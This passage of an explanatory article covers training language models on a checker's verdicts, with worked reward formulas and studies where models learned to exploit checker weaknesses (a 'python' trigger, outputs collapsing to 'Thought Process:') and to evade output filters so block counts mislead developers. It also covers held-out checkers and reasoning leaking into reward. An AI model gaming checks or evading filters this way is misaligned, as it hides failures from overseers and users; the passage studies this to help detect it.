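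OpenAI had already made other changes that take effect before any output filter. After an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems more strictly and strengthened its alignment training. It held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

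An evaluation before release is also a check, applied once to a whole model instead of to each answer. Its advantage is that a failure is hard to ignore, because the company loses a product. But the developer then has to decide what to do with the failed tests, and the most obvious use is to train the next model.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

Rejected outputs can become training data in several ways. Developers can write a better answer to each failed request and train on that, or they can use the checker's verdicts directly as a reward. A common version of the second method samples several answers to one request, gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

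$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each rejected answer has an $A_i$ of −0.58. If the checker accepts all eight or none, the model learns nothing from that request.

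The calculation contains the checker's verdict and not the truth. Training therefore reinforces a false acceptance as strongly as a correct answer.

The damage depends on the kind of error. If the checker errs at random, mistakes in both directions partly cancel out and the learning signal shrinks by the factor $a_g - a_b$, the same difference as in the correction for blocked outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Other models are more sensitive to wrong rewards, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% were wrong.

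Checker errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In one controlled experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a sound reward. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

Such weaknesses also occur without anyone planting them. Some language models used as judges approve answers that merely begin like reasoning. When researchers trained a model against one of these judges, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

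Few developers would miss a collapse as complete as that. A partial one is harder to spot, because training on a filter's verdicts also changes what the filter's count means. Take the faulty model from the earlier example, with 10,000 bad drafts per million, and suppose that training cuts the number of blocks by 90%. There are at least two ways this could happen:

| Per million drafts | Before training | Recognisable failures mostly gone | Model has also learned to evade the filter |
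|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts blocked | 9,500 | 950 | 950 |
| Bad drafts displayed | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of bad drafts caught | 95% | 66% | 16% |

In the middle column, the generator is almost seven times as reliable as before, but users see just as many bad answers. In the last column, users see ten times as many. The block count is the same in both columns, so the developer can no longer use it to judge whether training worked. Before the training, a fall in blocks would have been good evidence of a better model.

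A *held-out checker* is one whose verdicts never influence training. It can show whether filtering hides misbehaviour or helps to repair it, because the model has had no chance to learn the checker's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on programming tasks with leaky tests, which accept some wrong programs. The leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tests differed by only 0.20, so the reward alone would have been misleading.

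Sometimes a simple change to the outputs serves the same purpose. In another study in their synthesis, researchers trained a model against a checker that scores each reasoning step, then reworded the model's answers without changing their meaning. The rewording removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of what the model had learned was a style that the checker scored highly.

The held-out checker must recognise errors that the training checker misses. Two language models with similar blind spots would both approve the 5,000 bad answers in the last column. Human reviewers with access to sources, or tests that run the model's code, are better suited. The checker also loses its independence if developers use it too often. A team that tries 20 training methods and keeps the one with the best held-out score is selecting for that checker's mistakes, even though no training run used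 its verdicts.

Keeping checks for misbehaviour separate from training is difficult in practice. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and this works best if training has never rewarded the reasoning for looking good. But reasoning text leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the investment platform Webull's summary of Anthropic's disclosures. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. The Next Web also reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into training data, and that a mechanism for excluding such data failed repeatedly.

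Webull reports that a data bug caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic noticed and corrected the problem during training.
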